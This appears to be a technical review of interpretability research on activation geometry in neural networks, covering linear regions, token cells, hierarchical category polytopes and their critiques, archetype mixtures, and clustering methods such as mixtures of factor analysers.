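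boundary density = Hamming distance between the codes / distance between the activations

The division matters because images of different classes are usually further apart and would cross more boundaries for that reason alone. If two codes differ in 30 entries and the activations are 10 units apart, the density is 3. (In a deep network, a neuron can switch on and off again along the way, so this may undercount the crossings.)

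In the trained network, the density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7 in a test comparing the two averages). The difference grew in layers closer to the output, as one would expect if early layers represent edges and textures that many classes share. In an untrained network, same-class pairs did not have a lower density.

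This is the paper's best evidence, because the boundaries exist in both networks but relate to the classes only after training. A second version of the test gave a less clear result. Black and colleagues moved gradually from one image's activation to another's and measured the boundary density along the way. The density was highest where the predicted class changed most, but the trend was weak. In early layers, it also rose partway between images of the *same* class. Black and colleagues attribute this rise to the path leaving the set of activations that real images produce.

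### Scaling an activation

The third prediction is that, if boundaries mark where a direction stops being reliable, lengthening or shortening an activation should change the predicted class where the activation crosses many boundaries.

Black and colleagues scaled activations in an early layer of InceptionV1 and found that polytope boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and the origin. They saw the same peak in every direction they tried, including random ones, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. Beyond the original activation, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed often. They concluded that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

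The small example shows why the outer limit behaves differently. If we scale the point (0.4, 0.2) by a factor t, both neurons are on for every t above 5/3, and the output is y = 0.8t − 1. If y were the score of one class and another class had a constant score of 3, the prediction would change at t = 5, far from any region boundary. The predicted class changes when one score overtakes another, and two affine functions can cross in the middle of a region.

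The untrained network had no such peak, but it was a poor baseline because its activations converged on the same output for every image. A normalisation step in that version of InceptionV1 may have caused this, though Black and colleagues did not investigate. If they used the same untrained network to test boundaries between classes, that comparison is also less convincing than it looks.

### Reading directions between the nonlinear steps

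In the forum discussion that followed, one commenter argued that layer normalisation should encourage a model to use meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Layer normalisation rescales the stream vector by a factor that depends on all the features present. This doesn't matter if features are directions, but it could move an activation into a different region.

Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable but replied that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region is an infinite cone, so an activation's direction alone determines its region. On this view, regions are needed only to explain what a purely linear model cannot do.

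The commenter replied that the direction view had never assumed a linear network. Researchers read directions in the activations *after* a nonlinear step, then work out how the next step turns them into new directions. They had already explained a small network for modular addition this way. Even a network with random weights has polytopes, so their existence does not show that they are a good way to explain what a trained network has learned.

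Both sides of the exchange accept that the nonlinear steps are essential. They differ on whether we need a separate description for each group of regions, or whether one set of directions per layer, plus an account of the steps between layers, is enough. The matrix-factorisation result favours the second option, at least for the features found that way. The density result shows that training affects where boundaries lie, but not that an explanation has to mention them. Black and colleagues wrote that they were not sure the lens's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By 2025, Sharkey was working on a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations, which he described in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

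### Difficulties in transformers

The picture of flat-sided regions is exact for a plain ReLU network. A modern transformer departs from it in several ways.

Many models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input z by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. This probability is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.98 when z is 2. Black and colleagues describe an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk that uses these probabilities as the entries of a soft spline code. The map at any point is a weighted average of the maps for "on" and "off". The clusters of codes in GPT-2 small came from rounding each neuron to on or off, so the regions they describe exist only approximately in the model.

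Gated functions such as SwiGLU are harder to describe with linear regions because they multiply two linear functions of the activation. Even if we replaced the smooth gate with a sharp switch, the output on the "on" side would be quadratic rather than affine.

Layer normalisation changes the shape of the regions. If RMSNorm comes before the two neurons in the example, it turns both (0.4, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.6) into about (1.26, 0.63), so both now give an output of 1.53 and the scaling effect disappears. In general, only the direction of the stream vector determines which of the next block's neurons are on. If the neurons have no bias, as in Llama models, the boundaries are flat and pass through the origin, which is the special case Sharkey described. With a bias, the boundaries are curved cones.

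Length still matters, because the block adds its output to the original vector rather than the normalised one. The same update therefore changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

Attention is the hardest component to describe with linear regions. Its weights depend on the activations at other positions, so whether two activations at one position are processed the same way depends on the rest of the text. If we hold the attention weights fixed, attention is linear and we can use linear regions again, but only for that attention pattern.

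### One cell per token

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, study a transformer's final space, where the unembedding matrix gives every token a score. They divide this space exactly into one cell per token by assigning each point to its highest-scoring token. The cells depend only on the model's weights, so they are the same for any text, unlike the regions that other researchers fit to activations with Gaussian distributions.

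An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of a set of centres. A Laguerre diagram gives each centre a weight as well, and assigns a point z to the centre with the smallest value of

|z − c|² − ν

where c is the centre and ν is its weight, so a centre with a larger weight can claim points further away. Let γ be a token's unembedding vector and b its bias, if it has one. Ma and Wolfinger's theorem is that the cells form a Laguerre diagram with

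c = γ/2 and ν = b + |γ|²/4

Substituting these values into the formula above cancels the |γ|² terms and leaves |z|² − (γ·z + b). Since |z|² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value.

For example, let tokens A, B and C have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), with no biases. At z = (3, 1) their scores are 6, 2 and 2, so A scores highest. The centres are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.25, 0.25), with weights 1, 1 and 0.125. The adjusted squared distances from z are 4, 8 and 8, so A also has the smallest adjusted distance.

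Most current language models have no biases in the unembedding. Without biases, multiplying z by a positive number multiplies all the scores by that number, so every cell is a cone with its tip at the origin, and an activation's direction alone determines its cell. A token's cell is empty if its vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, because its score can then never exceed all of theirs.

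Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as a cell, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells. They note that a flat boundary can always separate two cells. This holds for any unembedding matrix, including a random one, so any evidence about the effects of training has to come from their experiments.

#### Categories and hierarchies

Ma and Wolfinger first tested how well a linear probe separates words for animals from words for plants, and words for events from words for acts of cognition. The word lists came from the lexical database WordNet. They represented each word by its cell's centre and weight, and compared this with two existing representations. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the cells gave an error of 11.1 per cent for animals and plants, against 12.1 per cent for unembedding vectors rescaled to vary equally in all directions. With shuffled categories, the error was about 50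 per cent. The 1-point advantage is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 5 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, the rescaled vectors had the lower error on the same task, at 8.7 per cent against 10.8.

The second experiment looked for hierarchy. For tokens j and k, Ma and Wolfinger define

domination of k by j = νⱼ − νₖ − |cⱼ − cₖ|²

and state that if this is positive, the cell of k lies inside the cell of j. That cannot be right, because the cells are disjoint by definition. In the example, A dominates C with a score of 1 − 0.125 − 0.625 = 0.25, and by symmetry so does B. Yet C has a cell of its own, since it wins at (−1, −1), where the scores are −2, −2 and −1. The proof checks only one point, the centre of k. A positive score means that j outscores k at that point, not throughout k's cell.

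The score may still be useful as a measurement. Ma and Wolfinger tested whether a category word such as "animal" dominates its members more than it dominates random tokens on average. For four categories, this held for 59 to 88 per cent of members in Phi-2 and 45 to 92 per cent in the much smaller Pythia-70M, compared with slightly over 50 per cent for random words. For the token "Dogs", the score separated narrower terms such as "puppy" from broader ones such as "Animals", but the distance between centres did not.

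Without biases, the score simplifies to half of γⱼ·γₖ − |γₖ|², so it is high for tokens whose vectors are short and point in a similar direction to the category word's. Even if the model represented no hierarchy, "dog" would score higher than a random token because of similarity alone. The length of a token's vector may also partly reflect how common the token is. Comparing the score with plain similarity and word frequency would show how much the geometry of the cells adds beyond them.

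#### From the last layer to the middle ones

Ma and Wolfinger also extend the account to earlier layers, where each linear region can take the label of the cell that its activations eventually reach. Their theorem here covers only texts with a single token. That token can attend only to itself, so every attention weight is 1 and the attention block is linear. If the MLP blocks use ReLU or a similar function, the whole network is affine within each region.

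The theorem's formula leaves out normalisation, which divides a vector by its length and so is not affine. For models with smooth activation functions such as GELU, Ma and Wolfinger propose a ReLU network that closely approximates the model on a given dataset. Many such networks exist, with different regions, so the approximation doesn't identify a unique set of regions for the original model.

For longer texts, they split the attention output at each position into what the block would have produced if the token had attended only to itself and a remainder that comes from the context. They describe an activation as flowing through the regions of the single-token network while the context repeatedly moves it from one region to another. The split is exact, but the regions do not determine where the context will move an activation, and for most prompts much of the interesting computation happens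 in those moves.

The method they derive from this, the Geometric Lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and runs it through the remaining layers with every head attending only to the activation's own position. The top token at the end is the label. They tested it on prompts such as one that describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. Models named one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. Reading the label at layer 20 recovered the right city far more often:

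| Model | Normal output (Paris / London / Berlin prompts) | Geometric Lens at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% / 1% / 0% | 56% / 31% / 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% / 15% / 19% | 25% / 61% / 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% / 3% / 2% | 41% / 6% / 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% / 2% / 0% | 13% / 28% / 36% |

The Geometric Lens matched or beat two other methods for reading middle layers on every set of prompts. One of these, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the middle-layer activation. In Phi-2, it recovered the right city in only 5, 15 and 0 per cent of cases.

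The activation at layer 20 may not already "mean" Paris. The later MLP blocks still run and can add facts, so the label may describe what they compute from the activation without access to the misleading cities. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested the account by intervening on a model, for example by moving an activation across a cell boundary at a middle layer and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

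### What counting regions can explain

Theorists counted linear regions well before anyone used them to interpret networks. The count measures how complicated a function a network can compute, and it helps explain why depth is useful.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove a simple version for a straight line through the input space. Each neuron in the first layer switches at most once along the line, so n₁ neurons cut it into at most n₁ + 1 pieces. On each piece, each neuron in the second layer can again switch at most once, and so on. The number of pieces is therefore at most

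(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

A single layer of 96 neurons allows at most 97 pieces, while three layers of 32 allow up to 35,937. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) constructs transformers that approximate functions whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

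Trained networks use very little of this capacity. Qi and colleagues trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions made of a known number of straight pieces. For 16 pieces, the bound allows as few as 5 neurons, but the smallest network that met their accuracy target had 144. For 24 pieces, no network of up to 192 neurons succeeded.

Counting a trained network's regions exactly has become practical only for small cases. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) starts from one region inside a bounded area and uses linear programming to find which neurons' boundaries form its sides. It then crosses each side into the neighbouring region and repeats until it finds no new regions. It also returns each region's affine map. Random sampling is easier but tends to miss small regions, many of which lie close to the boundaries between classes.

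A harder task does not always give a network more linear regions. Qi and colleagues counted the regions exactly in a network with three layers of 32 neurons, trained to reproduce random labels on points in a square. Before training, the network had about 1,152 regions in the square. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had 3,929 regions when trained on 500 points but only 68 when trained on 10,000. The network failed to learn the harder 10,000-point task and ended up with a much simpler function than it started with. The count also depended on the training method. With 5,000 points, replacing the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent raised it from 452 to 962.

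These experiments use two or three input dimensions and random labels, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But the experiments do show that an untrained network can have many more regions than a trained one, so a high count isn't evidence of learned structure.

A count of regions also doesn't measure how much the function changes at each boundary. In the two-neuron example, multiplying the first neuron's weights and bias by 0.001 keeps all four regions, but the function now hardly changes at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. To learn what a region means, we have to look at which inputs fall in it and what its affine map does to them.

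## Categories as polytopes with concepts at the corners

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating a category in a language model as a polytope. Each member of the category has its own vector, and the tips of those vectors are the corners. On this account, the category {mammal, bird, fish} is a triangle.

The group's earlier method for finding directions relies on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". This doesn't work for "is an animal", because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. The new paper defines a vector for a single feature instead.

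### From directions to vectors with a length

The construction starts with whitening. Let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y. Its whitened version is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − the mean of γ)

This centres the cloud of token vectors on the origin and rescales it to have a variance of 1 in every direction. A matching change to the activations preserves the model's probabilities. In the new space, the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product, so a concept's reading and writing directions are the same.

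Adding an "animal" vector v to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. The addition changes the log-odds of "dog" over "owl" by v·(g(dog) − g(owl)). This change must be zero, so every animal word must have the same dot product with v. By the same reasoning, all other words must share a second value, which we can set to zero by choosing the origin. The vector's natural length is then how far animal words extend along its direction.

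Suppose four features have these vectors:

| Feature | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| Bird | (2, 0, 3, 0) |
| Fish | (2, 0, 0, 3) |

The vector for each kind of animal is the animal vector plus an offset orthogonal to it. Park and colleagues prove that perfect feature vectors would have to be arranged this way, and call the property hierarchical orthogonality. The step from mammal to bird is (0, −3, 3, 0), which is orthogonal to the animal vector, so steering towards animals doesn't favour birds over mammals. The mammal and bird vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.31 because both include the animal vector.

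The polytope for a category is the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is the set of all mixtures of them with non-negative weights that sum to one. In this example, the polytope is an equilateral triangle at right angles to the animal vector. The vectors for dogs and tigers would be the mammal vector plus further offsets in new dimensions.

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, also included a theorem that "natural" categories form simplices. A category is natural if the model can give its members any set of probabilities. The vectors for three members of such a category cannot lie on one line, because moving along that line could not change the probability of one member without also changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two.

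### Estimating the vectors

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This model has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average reading and little spread:

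direction ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w)

Here g_w is the whitened vector of a random word in the category, and the average reading sets the length. Because many categories have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, the covariance estimate was regularised.

The first version of the paper fitted each vector to 80 per cent of a category's words. The remaining words had readings close to the value the theory predicts. The step from parent to child was nearly orthogonal to the step from grandparent to parent, and plots of animal words showed the expected triangles.

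### Why random categories form the same shapes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues also examined these results in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), the critique that found near-orthogonality almost everywhere under the causal inner product. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each made of about 100 unrelated objects, and got simplices. The nonsense categories also seemed to show hierarchical orthogonality, as did the opposites joy and sadness. When they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, the animal categories still formed polytopes.

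The simplex result follows from elementary geometry. Points form a simplex if none of them lies in the flat space through the others, so three points form a triangle unless they are on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they are in one plane. Suppose we place k random points in d dimensions. The flat space through the first j points has at most j − 1 dimensions. If j is at most d, this flat space has zero volume in the whole space, so the next point lands outside it with probability 1. This holds for every point up to the (d + 1)th, so any k points in general position form a simplex when k is at most d + 1.

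In Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space, up to 2,049 category vectors will form a simplex unless something constrains them to a lower-dimensional subspace. Vectors for unrelated concepts such as sandwiches, France and running form a triangle, just as those for mammals, birds and fish do.

If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal. Every invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. For example, let six words have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and put the first three in an invented category. Its vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). A subcategory containing only the first word has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The offset between them is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the parent vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem requires.

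Whitening spreads Gemma's token vectors evenly in all directions. They can't all be orthogonal, but most pairs are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors would be. Golechha and colleagues conclude that invented hierarchies should approximately satisfy the theorem.

A similar calculation explains why nonsense categories look well separated in the plots. Whitened vectors have a typical length of √2,048, or about 45, so the average of 100 nearly orthogonal ones has a length of about 45/√100 = 4.5. Each of the 100 words then has a projection of about 4.5 onto the direction of that average, while other words have projections around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Any 100 words will therefore look like a separate category if we plot them along a direction computed from those same words.

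### What the shuffled control can rescue

Kiho Park, the lead author, disputed the result for opposites in a reply, pointing out that the critics never estimated a vector for joy for their plot. With both vectors estimated from the critics' own word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.22, so the vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposite. The theory predicts some overlap because both are emotions.

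Park agreed, however, that the first version lacked baselines, and the group added several. The most useful one shuffles the token vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". This keeps the cloud of vectors and the sizes of the categories but removes any connection with meaning. The published version gives these results for Gemma, and LLaMA-3-8B showed much the same pattern:

| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
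|---|---|---|
| Reading of held-out members (theory predicts 1) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine similarity of sibling categories | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| Cosine similarity of parent and offset, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, using a separate 70% sample of words for each category | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence. A nonsense category fails this test because a vector fitted to some of its words doesn't generalise to the rest. Real categories pass, so their words share a direction. The test may be somewhat easier than it looks, though, because the lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" among the training words and "dogs" among the test words.

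The third row confirms part of the critique. Orthogonality appears even with shuffled vectors because a child category's words are a subset of its parent's, as in the six-word example. Drawing a separate sample for each category removes this dependence, and only the real vectors stay orthogonal.

This result largely repeats the held-out test. If mammal words outside the animal sample have the same projection onto the animal vector as those inside it, so does their average, which is roughly the mammal vector. The offset between the two vectors then has zero projection onto the animal vector. With shuffled vectors, only the 70 per cent of mammal words that are also in the animal sample contribute to the projection, so the mammal vector's projection is too small and the offset has a negative cosine similarity with the animal vector.

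Another baseline replaces the parent with a random category, which moves the cosine similarity far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the orthogonality. But if the random category's vector p is orthogonal to the child's vector c, the offset c − p always has a negative dot product with p. The baseline therefore shows that a child's vector contains its parent's, which can happen just because the child's members are a subset of the parent's, even if the categories are meaningless.

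The group also tested steering by adding a vector of length one for the contrast between plants and animals. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Two similar tests raised the targeted log-odds by 9.8 and 14.4.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the vectors were computed from all the words, including the ones tested. By the calculation above, two random sets of 50 words would give a target effect of about 9, and two sets of 200 would give about 4.5. The small side effect isn't distinctive either, because an unrelated direction would also change the log-odds of random word pairs by about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

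Shuffled categories also form simplices, so no control supports the claim about simplices. The published paper moves that result to an appendix and presents the polytope as a definition, under which even unrelated words such as {dog, sandwich, running} have one. Park describes the contribution as giving feature vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. The theory makes the testable prediction that words should gather at fixed points corresponding to the corners. In the plots they are somewhat dispersed, and a fair test would check whether held-out words gather at those points more closely than shuffled ones.

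The orthogonality also depends on whitening and disappears when Park and colleagues use the ordinary inner product. Like the group's earlier method, this one covers only the last layer and single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits by fitting a linear map from a child concept's activation at one layer to its parent's at a later layer, so it can cover multi-word pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player".

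### Hierarchy from word counts

The shuffled control shows that the geometry depends on which word has which vector, but not why training produces it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that counts of nearby words are enough. They start from an association score for each pair of words i and j:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

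Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, approximately recovers the leading eigenvectors of this table. Nava and Wyart found that the average score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet's hierarchy.

Four words are enough to show what follows. Suppose the score is 2 for a word with itself, 0.6 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 0.1 for a plant with an animal. In the order flower, tree, bird, fish, the eigenvectors are:

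| Eigenvector (before scaling) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.8 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.4 | Plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.4 | Flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.4 | Bird from fish |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because siblings have a higher score than cousins. Nava and Wyart prove that the same ordering holds in binary trees of any depth, as long as the score is positive and falls with distance.

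They tested this on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than a baseline with shuffled labels did, in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. This pattern held with and without whitening, unlike the orthogonality that Park and colleagues measured.

Shuffled vectors fail the orthogonality test when it uses separate 70 per cent samples. Nava and Wyart also repeated this test on vectors built only from the fitted exponential formula, and these vectors approximately passed. So even the results that survive the critique can arise without a transformer or any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

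The formula assumes that the score depends only on distance in WordNet, so the hierarchy is built into these artificial vectors. The link to real text comes from the measured co-occurrence counts, which follow the formula only on average. The study leaves out ambiguous words and does not model how a transformer learns. Nava and Wyart's conclusion that function does not drive the geometry goes further than their evidence. They show that word statistics are *sufficient* to produce the geometry, but a model could still use it, and they did not intervene on a model to check.

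### Activations as sums of mixtures

Other researchers have proposed that a whole cloud of vectors fills a polytope. Tikhonov (2021), in *Shape of Elephant*, reported that the 50,000 most frequent words in two sets of 300-dimensional word vectors form a simplex, with corners for topics such as food, religion and sport. When the words were projected onto the plane through any three corners, an average of 98 per cent fell inside the triangle formed by those corners.

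The method makes this result likely because it takes candidate corners from the extremes of the principal components and discards those whose triangles leave out many words. About 85 per cent of words also fell inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle, so a round cloud with a few distant points might give much the same result.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal for DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. The model computes an activation for each patch of an image. The researchers first trained an SAE with 32,000 latents and found that the latents overlapped more than random vectors would. The activations within one image also varied smoothly between a few extremes, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position.

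Fel and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of mixtures, an idea they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Each mixture combines a few fixed points, called archetypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For an image patch showing a rabbit, the activation might be the sum of a mixture of animal archetypes, a mixture of positions in the image and a mixture of depths. The possible values of each mixture fill a polytope, and the possible totals fill the Minkowski sum of those polytopes, which is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each. For example, the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a segment perpendicular to it is a prism.

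Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature can grow stronger without limit. If activations are instead mixtures of archetypes, an archetype is at its maximum when it has all the weight, so steering towards it should stop helping once the activation arrives there. Steering effects often level off, but layer normalisation could also cause this, because once the added vector is much longer than the original activation, adding more of it hardly changes the direction that the next block receives.

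The theoretical argument is based on attention. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies inside their convex hull. Each head's output then passes through its own matrix, and the results add up to a point in the Minkowski sum of the transformed hulls. The argument is correct, but it also holds for untrained networks. The value vectors change from image to image, so the proof doesn't give a fixed set of archetypes. It also leaves out what the MLP blocks and earlier layers add to the residual stream.

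Fel and colleagues report three kinds of evidence from ImageNet photographs:

- Straight lines between activations move away from the values that real images produce, while paths through neighbouring activations stay close to them.
- Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstruct activations as well as the SAE does, or better.
- The archetypes' weights show groups that tend to be active together.

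The first result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. It fits better if each activation is a sum of points from only a few of the polytopes, as the hypothesis also states, because the set of such sums need not be convex. Paths through neighbouring activations stay close to real data by construction.

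The second result supports describing activations as mixtures, but the test used a single polytope per image, not a sum of several. Archetypes chosen for one image also have an advantage over a dictionary that must work for all images. The grouping in the third result may depend on the method used to find it, since the SAE's latents showed no such clear groups.

Even if the hypothesis is right, activations alone don't determine which polytopes were summed. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions (two concepts with three archetypes each), but also of three line segments (three concepts with two archetypes each). Fel and colleagues, who present the idea as a working hypothesis, suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to choose between these decompositions.

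## Clusters of activations and clusters of features

Mixtures of archetypes vary smoothly from one extreme to another. Activations could instead form clusters, whose members lie closer to one another than to the rest. Feature vectors could cluster too, with related features pointing in similar directions. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a model has two features with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is either absent or fully present. Its activations form four clusters, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), even though the feature vectors are perpendicular. Conversely, a hundred similar feature vectors whose strengths vary continuously would produce a cloud of activations with no gaps.

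### A place in activation space

Whether an activation belongs to a cluster depends on its position, not just its direction. The activations (2, 2) and (6, 6) have the same direction, but they are 5.7 apart and could belong to different clusters. Steering along a direction therefore differs from steering towards a cluster. Adding (1, 1) moves both activations the same way, but moving each one halfway towards a cluster centre at (4, 4) takes them to (3, 3) and (5, 5), so they move in opposite directions.

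A cluster also differs from a linear region because it depends on which texts the researcher ran through the model, while the weights alone determine a linear region. The clusters that Black and colleagues found for the polytope lens are an example.

### How clustering can mislead

The most common clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It always returns k groups, even if the data have no clusters. For example, k-means with k = 2 splits a single bell curve at its peak, where the points are densest, and this split accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. Assigning the same points to two groups at random would account for almost none, so a comparison with shuffled groups makes the two halves look like real clusters.

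*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) found this problem in published claims about language models, including Abrahao's own. By some measures, k-means groups of activations had looked hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones. Abrahao then ran k-means on random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The real groups were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well separated as the groups of random points. This baseline is strict because real categories stretch the cloud of activations, and the Gaussian has the same stretch. The true effect may therefore be larger, but not as large as the comparison with shuffled groups implied.

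Two-dimensional maps made with UMAP or t-SNE can be similarly misleading. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, but in 2,304 dimensions 2,305 points can, so a flat map has to distort most distances. Both methods are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close and make little attempt to preserve longer distances. The size of an island on the map, or the gap between two islands, is therefore a poor guide to the original space. The map may also split a continuous cloud into islands, depending on how many neighbours the user sets the method to consider. Any grouping that appears on a map therefore needs to be tested on the original vectors.

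### Mixtures of factor analysers

k-means describes each cluster by its centre alone, as if all clusters were round. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a more flexible description called a mixture of factor analysers. It assumes that each activation x comes from one of K regions. If it comes from region k, then

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in that region mostly vary, and the factors z give the position of x along them. The noise ε is independent across coordinates, and its variances are the same in every region. Both z and ε are normally distributed, so each region is a stretched Gaussian cloud without a sharp edge.

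Suppose region A has its centre at (10, 0) and region B at (8, 3). Each has a single loading, (0, 2), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. K-means would assign the activation (10.1, 3) to B, because B's centre is closer. The mixture model assigns it to A, because moving 1.5 loadings from A's centre reaches (10, 3), which leaves only 0.1 to be explained by noise. If the activation came from B, noise would have to explain a difference of 2.1, which is more than four standard deviations.

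Rotating a region's loadings among themselves leaves the cloud unchanged, so the individual loadings are not unique and only the subspace they span has a definite meaning.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, starting from centres that k-means had found in a smaller sample.

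#### What the regions contain

A language model labeled a sample of regions using typical contexts for each. Some regions were narrow and covered little more than one token. A region for "National", for instance, had loadings that separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad and covered a theme such as film genres. As the number of regions increased, a larger share of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions.

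The mixture describes an activation with two main parts, a centre and an offset within the region, while an SAE adds up dozens of latents. Weighted by length, 96 per cent of the mixture's parts were interpretable in context, compared with 29 per cent for published SAEs. These figures are not quite comparable, because annotators judged the mixture's offsets by looking at neighbouring activations, whereas a language model judged the SAE latents by checking prewritten descriptions against the text. A centre also includes any offset that all activations share, which increases its length and therefore its weight in the score.

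Shafran and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixtures in every setting. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had a slightly lower error than the SAE (4.48 against 4.60), and at layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had a much lower error.

#### Localisation

They then tested whether the method can locate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. If a part carries a city's continent, copying it from an activation for Tokyo into one for Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia. Three of the variables were attributes of places, from a dataset called RAVEL. The fourth, from a multiple-choice task called MCQA, was a pointer to the position of the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

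| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM (supervised) | DAS (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
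| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DBM learns from labelled examples which components to copy, and DAS learns a subspace. The mixture beat the SAEs on every variable and came close to DAS on several. However, Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training texts, whereas the published SAEs were trained on general text. The mixtures were also smaller than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions.

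It is also unclear whether the division into regions produced the gain. A single factor analyser, which has no regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL. It reached only 35 per cent on the answer-position task, from which Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables need local structure. But PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 per cent on that task for Gemma and beat the mixture for Llama. The single factor analyser may have scored poorly because it had too few dimensions.

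#### Steering

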